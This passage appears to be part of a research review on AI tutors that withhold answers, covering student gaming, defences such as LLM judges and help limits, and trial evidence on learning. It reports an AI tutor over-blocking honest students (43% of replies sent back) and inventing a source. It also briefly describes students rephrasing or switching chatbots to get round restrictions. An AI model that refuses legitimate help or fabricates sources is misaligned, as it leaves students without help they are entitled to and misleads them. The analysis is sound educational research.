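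Kobler and colleagues also report that students avoided guidance by ignoring it (49.0%), rephrasing their question to get past it (20.8%), or asking outright for the answer (18.3%). These percentages are probably shares of the occasions when students resisted, not of all the times a tutor offered guidance. If they covered every offer, the paper's formula would give a resistance score above 0.4, but the reported score is about 0.23.

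Two of the tutors served the same biochemistry students at different points in the semester. The first gave answers when pressed, while the second kept asking questions until students showed that they understood. Resistance was about twice as high with the stricter tutor (0.33 against 0.16), but conversations with it were longer (an average of 14.5 messages against 9.0) and slightly more exploratory. Students used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when they were more tired and closer to exams, so strictness may not account for all the extra resistance.

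Exams strongly affected when students used the guided tools. A single exam week accounted for 59.7% of the stricter tutor's use, and even the most evenly used tool had 41.1% of its use in one week. Students also wrote shorter messages during assessment periods.

The paper is less clear about whether students paste in their assignments. According to its abstract, students in courses with a built-in chatbot copy in assignment questions word for word and ask for solutions. But according to the results section, students rarely copy in assignment text, and human raters found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked. The human ratings seem to be the better evidence, because the automated measure performed badly.

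Some students don't take the answer even when they can get it with one click. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025) studied 885 students on an introductory programming course whose AI tutor had a "See Solution" button that switched off its restrictions. Half of them used the button on at least one of three problems, and 14% used it on all three. Weaker students were more likely to use it, and they used it close to the deadline because they had started later. Some of those who never pressed the button may have got their answers from another chatbot, which the study couldn't observe.

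### Why students ask for the answer

In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students in China about conversations from their own chat histories. Five had used a chatbot to solve quiz questions, and four of these admitted copying the answers when a deadline was close. When they had enough time, all five preferred to understand the solution. One said that if a quiz had nothing to do with the exam, "I just copy the answer".

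The students had mixed views about a chatbot that withholds answers. Across essays, quizzes and programming projects, six of the 16 said they would switch to another model or give up on the chatbot if it refused. Three students who planned their essays before asking a chatbot to write them were open to guidance, although one wanted it only for important work such as publications. Two students said that getting the reasoning and the answer together on quizzes made them less willing to try a problem themselves. The students were saying what they would do, and the sample is too small to estimate how common each view is.

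Boredom is a less certain explanation. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely in 2004, because the students who gamed most were off task in other ways about as often as everyone else (15% of the time, compared with 14%). They suspected that students either cared more about finishing than learning, or gamed on the steps they found hardest. Education Week (2011) describes a later study in which students gamed when they felt frustrated or disliked the subject. According to Roll and colleagues, some students also have mistaken beliefs, such as that only weak people ask for help or that a correct answer means they have achieved the goal.

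Students may write "just tell me" for different reasons, and a tutor should respond differently depending on the reason. A student with an hour until the deadline may accept a quick worked example now and a practice problem tomorrow. A bored student who already knows how to expand brackets needs a harder problem or permission to move on. A student who has never learned to expand them needs an explanation, and refusing to give one will only confirm to the student that the tutor is no use.

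### Ways around a tutor

A student who wants the answer from a tutor that withholds it can ask repeatedly, pretend to be confused, offer guesses for the tutor to confirm, or leave for an unrestricted chatbot.

Honest students also ask repeatedly, say they are confused and make guesses. The algebra student's "is it 4x − 12?" could come from careful work or be the third guess in a row. An adaptive tutor that gives more help after each failure also rewards students for failing on purpose. A tutor that responds less to failure is harder to exploit, but it leaves more struggling students stuck.

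A tutor that withholds answers can't stop students from getting them elsewhere. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot that an instructor built for a university course of about fifteen students. It was "excellent" for students who were willing to engage but "useless" for those who wanted the answer, because they could open an unrestricted model in another browser tab. Study modes that students can switch off have the same problem, though students in supervised classes seem to seek answers much less often.

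### Defences and their costs

Older tutoring programs made students wait before each new hint, or left out the final hint that gave the answer. A delay gives students time to read, but it also holds up those who have read the hint and need the next one. Without the final hint, some students stay stuck. When Baker and colleagues reviewed these measures in 2004, nobody had conclusively shown that they worked.

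Another defence is to require an attempt before giving more help, as Khan Academy does, but students can meet that requirement by guessing. Older programs discouraged guessing by letting students advance only after they got enough problems right on the first try. Baker and colleagues found that patient students could still get through, because the program eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones. Teachers also moved students on so that they didn't fall too far behind the class.

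A tutor could instead try to detect gaming and change its behavior only for the students who do it. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a tutor that checks for signs such as repeated "idk" messages and withholds the answer until the student makes an effort. Six experts compared it with an ordinary chatbot in 24 test scenarios and preferred it 91.7% of the time. But they judged dialogues rather than learning. A tutor like this can also mistake confusion for a lack of effort.

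Detection is also difficult because students spend so little time gaming. Suppose a detector catches 90% of gaming and wrongly flags only 5% of honest work. If students game 3% of the time, as in Baker's classrooms, about 64% of the detector's alarms will be false. Kobler and colleagues had a similar problem. Their software flagged 72% of conversations with the exam-practice tool as tied to an assignment, while human raters flagged 7%.

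Teachers can discourage gaming if they can see it. Baker and colleagues suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, though they recognised students might learn to look busy. Baker later observed that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. Making gaming visible also reduces students' privacy, and Kobler and colleagues warn that schools could use their measures to monitor students inappropriately. If a tutor is too strict, students may turn to another chatbot, where the teacher can't see what they ask.

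### Four tests for a supervised tutor

Developers can also check each reply before the student sees it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a system that does this for two undergraduate courses on data structures.

Before each reply, ordinary program code sets a limit on how much help the tutor may give. The limit is one of eight levels, from encouragement alone to a complete working program. It is based on records of what the student has mastered, so arguing with the tutor won't raise it. Weaker students get a higher limit, and anyone who shows faulty code can get at least a description of the approach in words. After the tutor drafts a reply, other software removes any solution code the limit forbids. In risky cases, an LLM judge also compares the draft with the limit and can require a rewrite. The judge never sees the student's message,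 so the student can't influence it directly.

Pisan set four tests that the tutor had to pass:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No revealed solutions | No solution code reaches a student who is trying to extract it |
| Little interference with honest requests | The judge sends back at most 5% of replies to honest students, and the system blocks none |
| Limits hold under pressure | At least 95% of replies stay within the limit on help |
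| Secure mastery exams | No student passes by manipulating the system or because grading fails |

The 5% ceiling matters because it is the only test that measures harm to honest students. A tutor that refused every request would pass the other three. Pisan considers too much blocking the more harmful error because students who are refused too often go back to unrestricted chatbots.

In the first run, the judge sent back 43% of replies to honest students. Some of these students had shown faulty code, but the system had set their limit too low for the tutor to give them any real help with it. In other cases, the tutor had invented a source because its instructions required it to support every claim about the course. After several rounds of fixes, the judge sent back none. Under deliberate pressure, the tutor stayed within its limits in about 77% of replies at first and in all of them after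 tuning.

Each run used only about two dozen scripted messages, and Pisan kept adjusting the tutor until it passed on them. Even if all 24 had been honest requests and the system had sent back or blocked none of the replies, the true rate could still be nearly 12%, far above the 5% ceiling. The ceiling also covers only such replies, and the judge mainly checks for too much help, so a tutor that answered every honest question with "Keep going!" could probably pass all four tests. Developers would also need to test whether honest students get enough help to take the next step.

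### Is it paternalistic to withhold answers from adults?

All the students who discussed quizzes with Lin and colleagues thought they should decide for themselves whether to see an answer. Adults have other demands on their time, and someone who needs one equation solved for work may never need to expand a bracket again. A tutor that refuses to give the answer replaces that person's judgement about what is worth learning with the developer's.

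The six instructors Lin and colleagues interviewed generally replied that copying defeats the purpose of a quiz, which is to practise the reasoning students need in the exam. Students who join a course have also accepted some of its demands, and other people rely on a qualification to judge what its holder can do. Research on performance and learning has also found that students often misjudge how much they are learning. An adult can still get the answer elsewhere. Pisan accepts that a determined student can always do so, and aims only to make the guided route the easiest.

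This reply works well for assessed coursework but much less well for adults studying on their own, who have made no agreement with a teacher. The evidence that withholding answers would help them is also limited.

A tutor can respect an adult's choice and still encourage them to try first. One instructor suggested that the tutor explain at the start why it is asking questions, and promise to give the correct solution at the end. The "See Solution" button goes further by letting students decide when to stop. Five of the six instructors wanted restrictions to be on by default for quizzes and essays. One argued that an optional study mode won't change much, because students who want to learn will do so in any mode and the rest will switch to a model that gives answers. But default restrictions have the same problem, since they don't apply to other companies' chatbots.

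Courses can also give students a reason to learn that doesn't depend on the tutor. The instructor with the Socratic chatbot now ends the course with a one-to-one conversation in which each student has to defend their work. Students may use AI to produce the work, but copying an answer they can't explain won't help them defend it. This is practical with fifteen students but much harder with several hundred.

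## Do students learn more? The trials

Researchers have to test students without the tutor to find out whether it helped them learn. Few studies do this. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim each supports. Seventy-six at least assess the quality of the teaching, and 27 look at what students do next. Of the ten that measure learning, only one tests whether students can apply what they learned to new material or still remember it after a delay.

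Effects in the larger trials range from a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation to a loss of more than a third. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the researchers compared the tutor with and whether students could avoid using it.

### Answers compared with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the high-school trial mentioned earlier, which involved nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise maths with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. For each of four topics, teachers first went over the material with the whole class, then students practised for 90 minutes and took a test without AI.

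The table gives the results from The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024), relative to students who practised without AI.

| Practice | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint version | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the test, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

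Success during practice was again a poor guide to learning, and it misled the students. Those with the hint version thought they had done much better on the test, and those with ordinary ChatGPT didn't think they had learned less.

The trial tests whether practising with a tutor leads to learning, and it is the best evidence that withholding answers prevents harm. But the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Ordinary ChatGPT solved only half of the practice problems correctly. Its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. The researchers gave the hint version the correct solutions, so it made far fewer mistakes.

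Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong explanations rather than copying. Students often asked for the answer, which suggests that copying mattered, but the trial can't separate the two causes. Adding a third chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them freely would have separated them. The distinction matters more now because current models rarely get school maths wrong, which should remove most of the harm from errors but makes copying even more tempting.

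### Lessons built around a tutor

Two trials compared an AI tutor with ordinary teaching and found clear learning gains from the tutor. In both, students used the tutor for the lesson itself, not as an optional extra.

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life scientists. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor, in consecutive weeks, so the researchers could compare the same student under both conditions. Half the students started in class and half started with the tutor. The class was a strong comparison because its instructors already used active learning and had refined the course over many years.

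On the test after each lesson, students averaged 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news article, reports that the median gain over what students knew beforehand was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes in class.

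The researchers had written separate instructions for each lesson, so this is good evidence that a carefully prompted tutor can teach new material well. It doesn't show which part of the design helped. For example, the benefit may have come from letting students at home go at their own pace, which a class can't do. The test also came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much students remembered a month later.

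Students didn't have to decide to use the tutor, either. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the home sessions took place at set times with supervision over Zoom. Kestin has since tried the tutor as a homework assistant and finds it promising for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the other trial, which involved 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training before the random assignment.

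Teachers planned each Guided Learning lesson and wrote the opening prompts for students to type. In class, the teacher introduced the topic, then students worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. The teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Assigning a class to Guided Learning raised scores by an estimated 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

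Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion has the same weakness as the Taipei trial's, because half the test covered topics that classes studied during the trial.

Stronger students gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If the average student gained 0.258, one who started a standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below would gain only about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, reading and experience with computers held the weaker students back. Reading seems especially likely to matter when the tutor teaches in text.

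The chats suggest that Gemini behaved much as Google intended. It asked a scaffolding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%. Conversations in which students mainly sought answers made up 5.0% of the total by volume. Another Gemini model classified the chats, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between scaffolding questions and direct solutions is very large.

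The trial therefore covers the whole path from a model trained for teaching to students' test scores, but it doesn't show that Gemini's questions caused the gain. Students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match chats to individual scores. The Guided Learning classes also had tablets, pair work and lessons their teachers had planned in a new way, and no group had the same conditions with a worksheet or an ordinary chatbot instead of Gemini. The tutor could account for most of the 0.258 gain or very little of it. Google describes the teachers' contribution as just as essential as Gemini's.

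### LearnLM with a human tutor checking

Eedi's trial with Google DeepMind also compared human tutors who edited LearnLM's messages with human tutors working alone. When a pupil's wrong answer in maths practice revealed a misconception, Eedi's website opened a chat. Random assignment determined whether a human tutor wrote the messages or only checked LearnLM's drafts, and the website presented the tutor as human in both cases.

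Pupils got 66.2% of new problems right after sessions with supervised LearnLM and 60.7% after sessions with human tutors alone. The 95% credible intervals, which each have a 95% chance of containing the true figure under Eedi's statistical model, run from 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM and from 55.8% to 65.4% for human tutors.

A reader of Eedi's newsletter objected that the ranges overlap. That doesn't settle the matter, because two ranges can overlap even when a difference is fairly certain. The widths of the ranges imply standard errors of about 2.6 and 2.4 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

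> √(2.6² + 2.4²) = 3.5 points

The observed difference of 5.5 points is about 1.55 times its standard error, which gives roughly a 94% chance that pupils really did better with supervised LearnLM. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and the true advantage could be small.

The trial tests whether a trained model's messages help pupils learn when someone else makes sure that the messages are good and that pupils use them. The tutors' edits to pace and tone may also have helped. In its commentary, No More Marking puts LearnLM's error rate at 0.14%, or about one message in 700. It adds that a textbook or an older tutoring program can do even better, since each error in its fixed text only has to be corrected once. The trial can't show how pupils would do with LearnLM alone, or with a general model given only a tutoring prompt.

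### A tutor that students could ignore

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested what happens when students have a tutor available but can choose whether to use it. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and maths software.

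Assigning a grade level to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimated gain for a student who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 standard deviations. Khan prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate of the effect of full participation, but it measures the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo.

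Most of the gain probably came from the practice problems. Students in the programme did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Older maths software has generally produced gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, while human tutoring averages about 0.3.

The second-year records show that students did not talk to Khanmigo much. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

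In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor more visible by opening the chat automatically when an exercise loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Students still had to think of something to ask, which is hard for someone who doesn't know why their answer is wrong. The newer version of Khanmigo addresses this more directly by offering to work through a problem after a wrong answer, but it reached schools after the trial.

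A shorter experiment in the same district came closer to testing that idea. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) covers more than 6,000 middle-school students who used a practice program called NUMI, some with AI help and some without. After a wrong answer, students without AI could look at a step-by-step example, while an AI tutor led the others through the solution. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers think the tutor helped because students can easily skim an example without finding out what they did wrong.

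Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered them more accurately. Everyone took a short test a week later, and Oreopoulos and Low describe the effects on scores as positive but small and imprecise. A tutor that gets students to respond after every mistake can therefore improve their next answers without clearly improving how much they remember.

### Lower grades with few users

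In October 2026, a trial at the University of Maryland seemed to show that an AI tutor did serious harm. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly assigned half the instructors to add a study assistant to their courses, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials each instructor picked.

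Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Playtech reports this as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students. Across all courses, the grade difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

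But only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such low use should have produced an effect close to zero, so the large falls are hard to believe.

The argument is easy to check. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the average fall for each user would have to be:

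> effect of access ÷ share who used it = −0.37 ÷ 0.15 = about −2.5 standard deviations

That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, a drop of about 28 marks out of 100, in many cases after a single session. The same calculation gives a fall of six standard deviations in participation, which is absurd. Use may have been somewhat higher in the courses behind the 0.37 figure, but these numbers would be plausible only if it had been several times higher.

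If access really lowered grades, the effect must have been mostly on students who never opened the assistant. Instructors who had it might have answered fewer questions or held fewer activities themselves. Offering an official AI assistant might also have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT or Gemini, which the researchers couldn't monitor. But that would require a large change in behaviour among students who mostly ignored the assistant.

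The two groups of instructors may also have differed from the start. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but each had only 15 instructors, and fewer in the same-course comparison, so one or two strict markers could noticeably lower a group's grades. Unlike scores on a common test, final grades also depend on the work each instructor sets and how they mark it. Differences between instructors might also explain the fall in participation, since an instructor who sets fewer quizzes will record fewer quiz attempts. Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments that students handed in, which fits this explanation better than a large drop in effort.

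The assistant was rarely set up to tutor. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of the term. About 73.8% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The university had also expected students to use it for practice quizzes and feedback, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026).

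The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a tutor that withholds answers affects learning. It is much stronger evidence that students will ignore an assistant if a university simply adds it to their courses. The lower grades are still worth a follow-up with more instructors and a common exam, because a real effect on students who never used the tool would be important.

### The problem of low use

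Low use is an old problem in educational technology. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a learning program as its makers recommend. AI tutors seem to have the same problem. According to LA School Report, students in one programme averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

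Low use also makes a good tutor's effect hard to detect. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of students who use it by 0.3 standard deviations, and 15% of the students offered it use it. The average effect of offering it would be 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045 standard deviations. Most trials couldn't distinguish that from zero.

The table compares how students came to use the tutor in five of the trials.

| Trial | How a chat started | Use | Result |
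|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Students worked with the tutor in a supervised session | Built into the lesson | Test average of 4.4, compared with 3.6 in class |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers gave students prompts to type | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | +0.258 SD |
| Eedi | The website opened a chat after a wrong answer | Built into the practice | 66.2% of new problems right, compared with 60.7% with human tutors |
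| Tennessee | Students chose whether to write, during set practice time | The median student wrote on a third of practice days | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Maryland | Students chose whether and when to open it | 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in grades, probably not because of use |

The best results come from the trials where students didn't have to seek help. This compares separate studies, which differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and what the tutor replaced. But it fits the Tennessee trial, where setting aside time got students to practise, but they mostly didn't ask the tutor for help, even with a free program and a teacher in the room. In Sierra Leone, the conversation with Gemini was the classwork, and many teachers used it for longer than the researchers had asked.

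Teachers may also be able to raise use by assigning the problems. Barshay describes a year in which about 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw, and their teachers chose the problems. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, though even here only 6% used the site for half an hour a week. Those who solved at least two scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did less. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use the website, so the keener ones may simply have done more of everything.

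Students who use an AI tutor more don't necessarily learn more. A Stanford University research brief, reported in Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, concludes that adding human oversight to an AI tutor improves engagement but not achievement. A student can guess at every prompt, and the adult checking on them may see only that they are busy. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants to use it as a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

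### Three claims about AI tutors

Adak and colleagues conclude that students can learn more with AI tutors, depending on how well the tutor structures its teaching, how much students engage with it, what the researchers compare it with and when they test for learning. They chose not to combine the trials into one average effect, which is sensible when one trial replaces a lecture and another adds a chat window to existing software. Their search ended in August 2026, so it doesn't include the Maryland trial.

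That answer is about AI tutoring as a whole, but a developer choosing how to build a tutor needs to know whether withholding answers prevents harm, whether it also increases learning, and whether a model trained for teaching works better than a general model with a good prompt. The evidence is much stronger on some of these questions than on others.

The claim that withholding answers prevents harm has the most support. The main evidence is the Turkish trial, although only the hint version of its tutor had the correct solutions. A broader review by Stanford researchers covers 52 studies that provide evidence about cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students in the reviewed studies generally learned more when they used AI for support, such as explanations or practice problems, than when they used it to complete their work, though neither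 use had consistently positive results. The review counts explanations as support, so it gives a reason to stop a tutor from doing students' work but not from explaining things.

It is much less clear that withholding answers helps students learn more. In Turkey, students who used the hint version did no better than those who practiced without AI. The gains at Harvard and in Sierra Leone came from whole lessons built around a tutor, and neither trial included the same lessons with a tutor that answered freely. The Carnegie Mellon experiment with adults comes closer to that comparison, but the Socratic group's small advantage may have come from its extra practice time. In the Taipei programming course, changing the chatbot's teaching instructions made no meaningful difference to exam scores. Adak and colleagues cite the conversational tutor Ruffle&Riley, which engaged students more than reading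 did but had no significant short-term learning advantage.

None of these trials tests whether a model trained for teaching beats a prompted one. Eedi compared LearnLM with human tutors, and Google compared Gemini with ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone. Harvard's tutor relied on detailed instructions for each lesson and beat a well-taught class. The Harvard and Sierra Leone results can't be meaningfully compared, because a test straight after a physics lesson at Harvard and a maths test after two months in a Sierra Leonean school measure different things. The evidence that training improves a tutor still comes from people and models rating its conversations.

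A direct test would give similar students the same lessons with two different tutors, then examine them without either. It would have to be large, because the difference between two good tutors is likely to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, a simple trial needs about this many students in each group:

> students per group = 16 ÷ d²

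Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 students in each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores would lower that number, and assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise it. If only 15% of students used their tutor, a difference of 0.1 among users would shrink to 0.015 overall, and each group would need about 71,000 students. Few universities could recruit that many. Khan Academy already compares versions of Khanmigo on real students, so it could run such a trial by adding a test some weeks later.
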